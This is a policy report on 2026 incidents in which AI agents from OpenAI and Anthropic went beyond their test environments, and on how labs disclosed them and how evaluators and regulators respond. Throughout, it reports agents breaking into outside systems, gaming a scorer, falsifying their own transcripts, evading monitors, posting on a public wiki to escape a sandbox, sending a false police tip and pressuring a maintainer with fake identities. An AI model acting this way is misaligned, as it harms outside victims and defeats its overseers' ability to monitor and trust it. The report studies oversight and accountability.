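OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September, and again in person at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised to notify affected parties immediately and then provide regular updates. He also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches.

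OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. The company no longer defends this choice, but it had some merit. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, and a search that large turns up a lot of activity that only looks suspicious. A lab that reported every such case would waste other people's time, and they would soon ignore its warnings. Early accounts are also often wrong, as Anthropic's was in July, and a premature public announcement can alert criminals to a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

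Most of these are reasons to delay publication. They are much weaker reasons to delay a private message to the victim, who needs to know only which system the agent reached, when, and how to check. The victim can then fix the security hole and save its records before they are routinely deleted. If an agency kept server logs for 60 days (an invented figure), notice on 12 August would have reached it six days before it deleted the relevant logs, and the email of 10 September would have come 23 days after.

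The other two cases also count against waiting to be sure. OpenAI worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because it contacted the company halfway through its investigation and the two shared what they had found. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, it might have taken much longer to find out. Anthropic's July errors did little damage because it had presented the report as its current understanding and promised to update it.

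The extra month was supposed to allow for a detailed account, but after 29 days OpenAI sent the agency only five paragraphs and an offer of supporting evidence. It could probably have sent most of that in August.

A sensible rule would have the lab tell the victim as soon as it had good evidence that an agent had reached a particular system, and label the notice as preliminary. The lab could take longer to prepare the public version. Europe's reporting template already works roughly like this for regulators.

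At the hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Without such a statement, a government can't tell whether a lab has nothing to report or hasn't looked. But the statement is only as reliable as the search behind it, and Anthropic's first search had already proved incomplete.

### Four researchers and a German wiki

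Neither the lab nor the victim revealed the DseWiki case. DseWiki is a German site where software developers could write and edit pages together. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. They stored results, traded answers to their tasks and left pointers for later agents. Some also tried to bypass their restrictions.

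Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the pages and reconstructed what had happened. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages from 11 May to 2 July, a period of more than seven weeks, and attributed them to 3,103 agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* instead gives 3,700 distinct names and a period of six weeks. The number of names may be larger because an agent can use several.

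Reuters reported the findings in early September, about two months after the last edit. OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The same entry describes agents making backup pages to escape a moderator's deletions, so a moderator had evidently noticed the unwanted pages months before the Reuters report and treated them like spam.

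It is unclear when the authorities learned of the incidents. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, though there is no obvious security reason to withhold the date. The date matters because a report filed before Reuters' story would mean the reporting channel worked without pressure from the press, whereas if it was filed later, the Commission may have learned from the news about the thousands of agents on a European website.

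Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside volunteers finding more sites where agents had gathered. This kind of search takes few resources and doesn't depend on the labs, but it works only when agents leave traces on public pages. It would not have found the intrusion at Medicare or any of Anthropic's three.

### Visa forms and a police tip

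Two of Anthropic's incidents reached public authorities directly, without any break-in. One was the batch of 20 visa applications to the State Department. The other was a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which came to light about 72 days later, in late September.

These authorities received the visa forms and the police tip directly, but they had no way to tell that an AI model in a test had produced them. An incomplete visa form looks like the work of a careless applicant, and police departments often receive false tips from people. Only the lab had the transcript showing where the forms and the tip came from.

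Labs can easily miss such incidents too. A search for hacking, like Anthropic's in July, could overlook a model that fills in a government form or writes to the police, because neither action is an attack. The harm can still be serious, since a false tip might send armed officers to somebody's door.

### Where the time went

The table gives the three delays for each case, in days. Detection is when the lab knew that its agent had affected someone outside the lab. "Unconfirmed" means no firm dates are available to count from.

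| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 | Same day | 1, though the victim had already published | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 14 | OpenAI, searching old runs |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3, for the two it reached | 3 | Anthropic, searching old runs |
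| Anthropic, visa applications | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; public in October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | About 72 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; public about two months after the last edit | Outside researchers, then Reuters |
| Google, Gemini | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Google disclosed it |

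Anthropic's row gives a range because the company dates the earliest incidents only to the month of April. The first two figures for Medicare are limits because OpenAI had documented the breach "by" 12 August and may have found it some days earlier.

Government testers do not seem to have found any of these cases, and only one victim, Hugging Face, is known to have recognised an AI agent in its systems. Hugging Face is a technology company, and the attack on it was large and noisy. Services Australia learned of its intruder from an email, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why government systems had missed it.

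Leaving aside whether any law required a report on Medicare, it is easy to work out how much difference a deadline that runs from discovery could have made to the 83 days:

- With 15 days from discovery, as in California, Australia would have heard by day 69.
- With 72 hours, as in New York from January, it would have heard by day 57.
- With instant notice, it would have heard on day 54.

Even a perfect rule of this kind would have left about two-thirds of the delay. Three days after identifying its three incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach. That would easily meet California's deadline and barely meet New York's, but the organisation that Anthropic's model had attacked in April still went nearly three months without a warning. In Philadelphia, a 72-hour deadline would have started running only after about 72 days.

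Lawmakers can't sensibly start a reporting deadline at the incident itself, because a lab can't report what it doesn't know about, but they could require labs to look for incidents. Suppose a lab had to search its agents' transcripts once a month for signs that an agent had reached an outside system, and then had 72 hours to tell the victim. If each search found every incident, an incident would go unnoticed for 15 days on average and about 30 at most, so the victim would know within about 33 days. If a search caught only 80% of incidents, and each month's search covered the older runs again, one incident in five would wait at least an extra month and one in 25 at least two, which would still compare well with Medicare.

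The obvious objection to reviewing transcripts is the cost. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, which would be over $180 million for a full year. Smaller developers couldn't afford that, but they also have far fewer transcripts to read. Part of OpenAI's spending is on old transcripts, since Kwon told the inquiry that the review goes back to November 2025. If a lab will eventually read its old transcripts anyway, it saves little by waiting, and the people its agents have affected lose months in which they could have checked their own systems.

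## Who checks a lab's account of its own safety?

A lab that searches its agents' transcripts every month still decides what to search for, and outsiders have to rely on its own account of what it found. In 2026 a few outside groups had enough access to check. A non-profit investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI's offices, and British government testers recorded agents misbehaving on the government's own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let evaluators work among their staff. The terms of this work vary a great deal, though people tend to call all of it "independent".

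### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The model, usually through an API | The lab, the tester or a government | The tester, often only with the lab's approval | The lab |
| Investigation after an incident | Records of one event, and some of the staff who handled it | The investigator, in the main case so far | The investigator, after the lab's redactions | The lab, and any regulator that reads the report |
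| Embedded evaluation | Models in training, internal code and documents, staff | The lab or the evaluator | Depends on the contract | The lab |
| Formal audit | The company's practices, compared with a standard | Usually the company | Depends on the law or contract | The lab, and a regulator if the law gives it a role |

Tests are the most familiar kind of check. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

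Anthropic's terms for a later test were a little looser. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final text. METR assessed whether the model could speed up AI research. It explicitly excluded the model's alignment, so a bank would be wrong to read the assessment as a general verdict on safety.

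A tester with no legal power can still get a product fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US testing centre, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI plainly wanted to hear about these flaws, since criminals could have used them against its customers, but labs have less reason to welcome a finding that is embarrassing and hard to fix.

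### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside investigation so far. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

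OpenAI gave the team a copy of the main message board, where agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The team couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also put off limits to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset.

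For the team's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. The first set was about a fifth of what the team eventually read.

To check the larger set, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good test because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so a missing transcript would have left some messages without a match.

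OpenAI's technical report came out the same day as Wijk and colleagues' work and drew partly on it, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI's timeline shows when staff noticed each warning sign, while Wijk and colleagues reconstruct what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them.

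Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The same belief led agents to research how to falsify their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. Every case the team found was a small, obvious experiment. Still, this may be the finding that other labs most need to act on, because labs, monitors and investigators all rely on transcripts.

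### What the investigators could not examine

METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised security, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a pattern. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigation covered only 18 days of activity, so it could not have tested that claim.

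One exclusion also weakened the team's evidence on the questions it did examine. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it. The team had no transcripts from that later intrusion because it was out of scope. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out.

There was also far too much text for three people to read. The team delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent flagged the summary as possibly overstating the problem, because the other agents on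 the message board had approved the change.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not.

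More worryingly, the investigators write in a footnote that they knew a report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Although METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, it relies on OpenAI to invite it back.

METR has proposed much broader investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the lab's countermeasures address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

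### 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

A government tester can avoid some of these limits by producing its own evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability that went wrong in July 2026. Staff ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. They had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

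On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They then searched the transcripts and found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

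| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are a poor guide to how the models compare. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

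But AISI did not need a lab to tell it what had happened or to select the transcripts. It also looked at whether its agents knew that their actions were real, which is relevant to the explanation in Anthropic's July report that the models had thought they were in a simulation. The results were mixed.

AISI still depends on the labs to supply the models and agree to switch off the filters. It also found the behaviour by luck, during a test meant to compare two practice networks. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the agents had been active since 25 July by the time AISI noticed. AISI plans to have METR, an outside group, review the incident.

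### Evaluators with employees' access

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation on 12 September, and Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the first evaluator six days later. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, assess alignment and deliberately try to make models misbehave.

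According to Anthropic, this sort of access lets evaluators observe a model during training, talk to staff, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In the example of the engineer who finds a monitor switched off, an embedded evaluator might see the gap in the logs without relying on her to report it.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's investment would average at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the yearly allocation AP reports for CAISSI.

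On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for:

1. evaluators that labs do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with the labs, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
2. several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree
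3. publication of methods, findings and terms, with only narrow and temporary redactions
4. protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
5. the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees

Accenture fails the first condition. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic, and it is to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture would have to explain this to the clients it had recommended Claude to. Accenture also has a similar deal with OpenAI, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but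 would create the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

Neither lab appears to have directly answered the letter's point about commercial ties. Anthropic's announcement explains its choice by saying that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice and that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic is paying directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

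Urgency is a decent reason for a lab to pay an evaluator itself, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator should be one of the lab's biggest customers. Accenture's size may be the real reason, since it can hire quickly and the specialist non-profits are small.

### What had begun by December

The most concrete results come from a pilot that started before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

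They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. An outsider testing the finished model through an API would very likely have missed the first flaw, because it was in a monitoring system that only OpenAI could see.

OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A rival lab with a similar monitor therefore learned that such an exploit exists, but probably did not learn enough to check for it.

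On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
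| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the clearest terms. It will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

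A stricter rule applies to what staff tell Apollo. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor had been off for three weeks. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that these agreements give assessors far less access than an employee has. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. thezvi still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say over much of what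 the assessors investigate. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises come from the companies' own announcements.

OpenAI says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Labs also fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. That fear is reasonable because few people can do this work and they often change employers. It justifies supervised devices and careful redaction, but not letting the lab choose which staff an evaluator may interview.

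OpenAI's staff may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators even when the company permits it. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less.

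Less is known about progress at Anthropic. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* mentions that Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access, but the report is secondhand and gives no details. As of December, neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have announced that Faculty's team has started work.

### What an audit would add

Evaluators mostly choose a question and investigate it, while an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company complies with a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to use non-public information to verify labs' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions.

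They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. The second requires more access and less trust, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Many of the writers work for organisations that evaluate AI or may one day audit it, so they have some interest in the market they recommend. Their admission that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible makes the proposal more credible.

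The rules so far ask for much less:

- **Illinois.** SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The first will come at least 17 months after the Hugging Face break-in.
- **California.** Neither SB 813, on independent verification organisations, nor AB 1405, on the register of auditors, appears to oblige a lab to hire an auditor.
- **European Union.** The Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. A lab can do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
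- **White House Accord.** The six signatories' promise to hire external auditors is voluntary.

California's bills became law after OpenAI dropped its opposition to them. AI Central, a commentary site, argues that the labs have largely written the response to their own failures, and that audits examine company procedures even though the July break-in was an engineering failure. The criticism of audits is fair only if auditors check only paperwork. An auditor could test whether a sandbox is sealed, but the audit standard would have to require it.

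The accord has a similar weakness. According to CNBC, it asks companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI has said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If those assessments count in full, OpenAI could satisfy the accord without anybody checking whether it keeps its own rules. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have no agreed standard to apply.

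### Paid insiders and outsiders who see little

Critics of embedded evaluation worry that an evaluator who is paid by a lab will go easy on it. Its defenders reply that an outsider who sees only the finished model can certify very little. Some invented figures help to compare the two problems. Suppose that 30% of labs' safety systems have a serious flaw, that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there, and that if a lab suppresses a finding, the published report looks clean. If a share s of flaws reaches the public report, the chance that a system with a clean report is still flawed is:

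0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

| Evaluator | Flaws found | Findings published | s | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with API access | 10% | All | 10% | 28% |
| Insider whom the lab can silence | 60% | A quarter | 15% | 27% |
| Insider free to publish | 60% | All | 60% | 15% |

The public learns almost as little from a clean report by the silenced insider as from one by the outsider, since both leave the estimate close to 30%. The lab, however, hears about 60% of its flaws from either insider and can fix them, so it can honestly find embedded evaluation valuable even when everyone else learns almost nothing from it.

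Refusing a lab's money does not fully secure an evaluator's independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, yet critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's own footnote about future invitations is better evidence of pressure, and the same pressure would apply to any evaluator that a lab is free to turn away. Payment by a company doesn't always compromise an evaluator's independence, since companies in other industries routinely hire financial auditors and security testers.

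Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the pressure by making auditors disclose financial relationships, using standard contracts so that a lab can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between labs and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Most of these measures need legislation or a lot of money.

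A less demanding remedy is to let evaluators state whenever a lab has removed something important, without revealing what it was. In the example, readers would then know if a finding had been suppressed, so a clean report without such a statement would be as informative as one from the insider who is free to publish, leaving a 15% chance of a flaw. METR had the right to make such statements when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo now has a version of that right. METR and Redwood did not have it in the pilot that found the exploit in OpenAI's monitor.

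## What can authorities do with what they learn?

Some authorities can make a lab fix a flaw in its monitor, whereas an outside evaluator who finds one can only report it to the lab and sometimes the public. But by December 2026, most of the authorities that had learned of the year's agent incidents had done no more than ask questions.

Suppose that in January 2027 a lab discovers that one of its agents rewrote the log its monitor reads, then copied files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, but the lab decides that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it must report the incident to California. It also tells the EU AI Office and CAISSI. Someone at these authorities has to read the report, judge how urgent it is, ask for whatever the lab left out, and test the model or the repair. If the lab resists, the authority may need to order changes or seek a penalty.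 Someone also has to tell other labs what to check. The table shows who can do each of these things.

| Step | European Union | California | US federal bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The AI Office, with a panel of outside experts | Cal OES must review labs' reports | CAISSI and the NSA's centre, if labs report voluntarily |
| Questions | Binding requests | Only the Attorney General, in an investigation | The FTC can compel answers; CAISSI and the Force can't |
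| Testing | Yes | No | CAISSI, if the lab agrees |
| Orders | Yes | Through a court | The FTC after a case; the Commerce Department on national security grounds |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | None announced for failing to report |
| Lessons for other labs | No duty confirmed | Anonymised annual summary | Voluntary guidance |

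### Questions that a lab has to answer

The EU's first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a model provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

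The Scientific Panel can also trigger a request. It consists of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A third of its members can authorise a request, while an alert about a dangerous model requires a simple majority, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. An alert allows the Commission to ask questions, evaluate the model and request changes.

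In the example, the AI Office could ask for the altered log, an explanation of how the agent was able to change it, and a count of the other agents that could have done the same. The count may be the most useful, because the lab may not know it and would have to search its records.

Anthropic counted three incidents in July and raised the count to four in September. If it had given the first figure in reply to an Article 91 request, its answer would have been wrong, and the Commission could have asked whether a more careful search would have found the fourth. The Commission can fine a lab for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, so labs have a good reason to search properly before they reply.

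### From evaluation to recall

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

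With access to the model, the AI Office could run the agent from the example in its own sandbox and see whether it tampers with logs again. But it might not be able to test the lab's fix, which would change the monitor and the agents' permissions on the lab's own computers. Article 92 provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model", so a lab might dispute a demand to test its monitor. The AI Office could still ask about internal safeguards in a structured dialogue, though it would then be relying on the lab's description of them.

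The EU has more intrusive powers over finished products than over the models behind them. According to Mondaq, when the AI Office investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, it can inspect the provider's premises and interview people. Articles 91 and 92, which cover the models themselves, don't mention either power.

Under Article 93, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may "request" that a lab comply with Articles 53 and 54, take steps to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A lab that ignores the request faces a fine, so the request works much like an order. If the lab offers its own commitments instead, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

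The first part of Article 93 lets the Commission ask a lab to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can request steps to reduce a serious risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If a lab only failed to report incidents, the Commission would probably have to fine it without first requesting that it comply.

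### How much a fine deters

The European Commission can fine a lab for breaking the AI Act, failing to answer a request or answering it incorrectly, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover.

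Suppose that a lab with a turnover of €20 billion expects to save €10 million in legal costs and lost sales by hiding an incident (both figures are invented). Its highest possible fine is €600 million. If it cares only about money, hiding the incident pays if the chance of that fine is below:

10 / 600 ≈ 1.7%

The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first offence. If the lab expected a tenth of that, it would save money on average by hiding whenever the chance of being caught was below 17%. Fines of that size deter a lab only if someone has a reasonable chance of finding out.

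In California, a single $1 million penalty would cost this lab less than it saved, even if it were certain to get caught. The state would have to prove more than ten separate violations, or rely on bad publicity, for the lab to lose more than it saved. Publicity may well matter more to a lab than the penalty, but it also gives the lab a reason to hide the incident.

### What the Commission has done since August

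The AI Office has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so his date may be more accurate.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

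dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) five days later. According to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web, which published the summary, had not verified this independently.

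Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both labs more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that the labs had been filing incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

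The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). That was 126 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KultureGeek counts only two requests to each lab. If that is right, the October reports may have been about the August requests, which covered much the same topics. The specific questions about incidents may then have come only in November.

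Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission intended to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission had not fined either company, and its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Four months is a long time to establish how many incidents two companies have had, but the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days, and a case based on wrong figures would help nobody. It also faces legal obstacles. The July break-ins happened before the Commission could fine anyone, which may give the labs an argument, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models under test. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects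 the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe a slightly different theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The decision also carries a political risk. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a formal case against two of the best-known American AI labs would probably revive that complaint even if the evidence were strong.

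The AI Office also has few people for this work. According to Agence Europe, the office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. METR's experience inside OpenAI would be very useful to the Commission. But experts who carry out an Article 92 evaluation must be independent of AI providers, and METR depends on labs' permission for much of its other work, so the Commission would have to decide whether METR is independent enough.

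### Cal OES can read a report but not insist on more

In the example, the lab's report to California could be very brief. Cal OES must review it, but the reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, doesn't specify what a review involves or set a deadline for it. An analyst could call the lab to ask how the agent got permission to change the log, but the lab could decline to answer.

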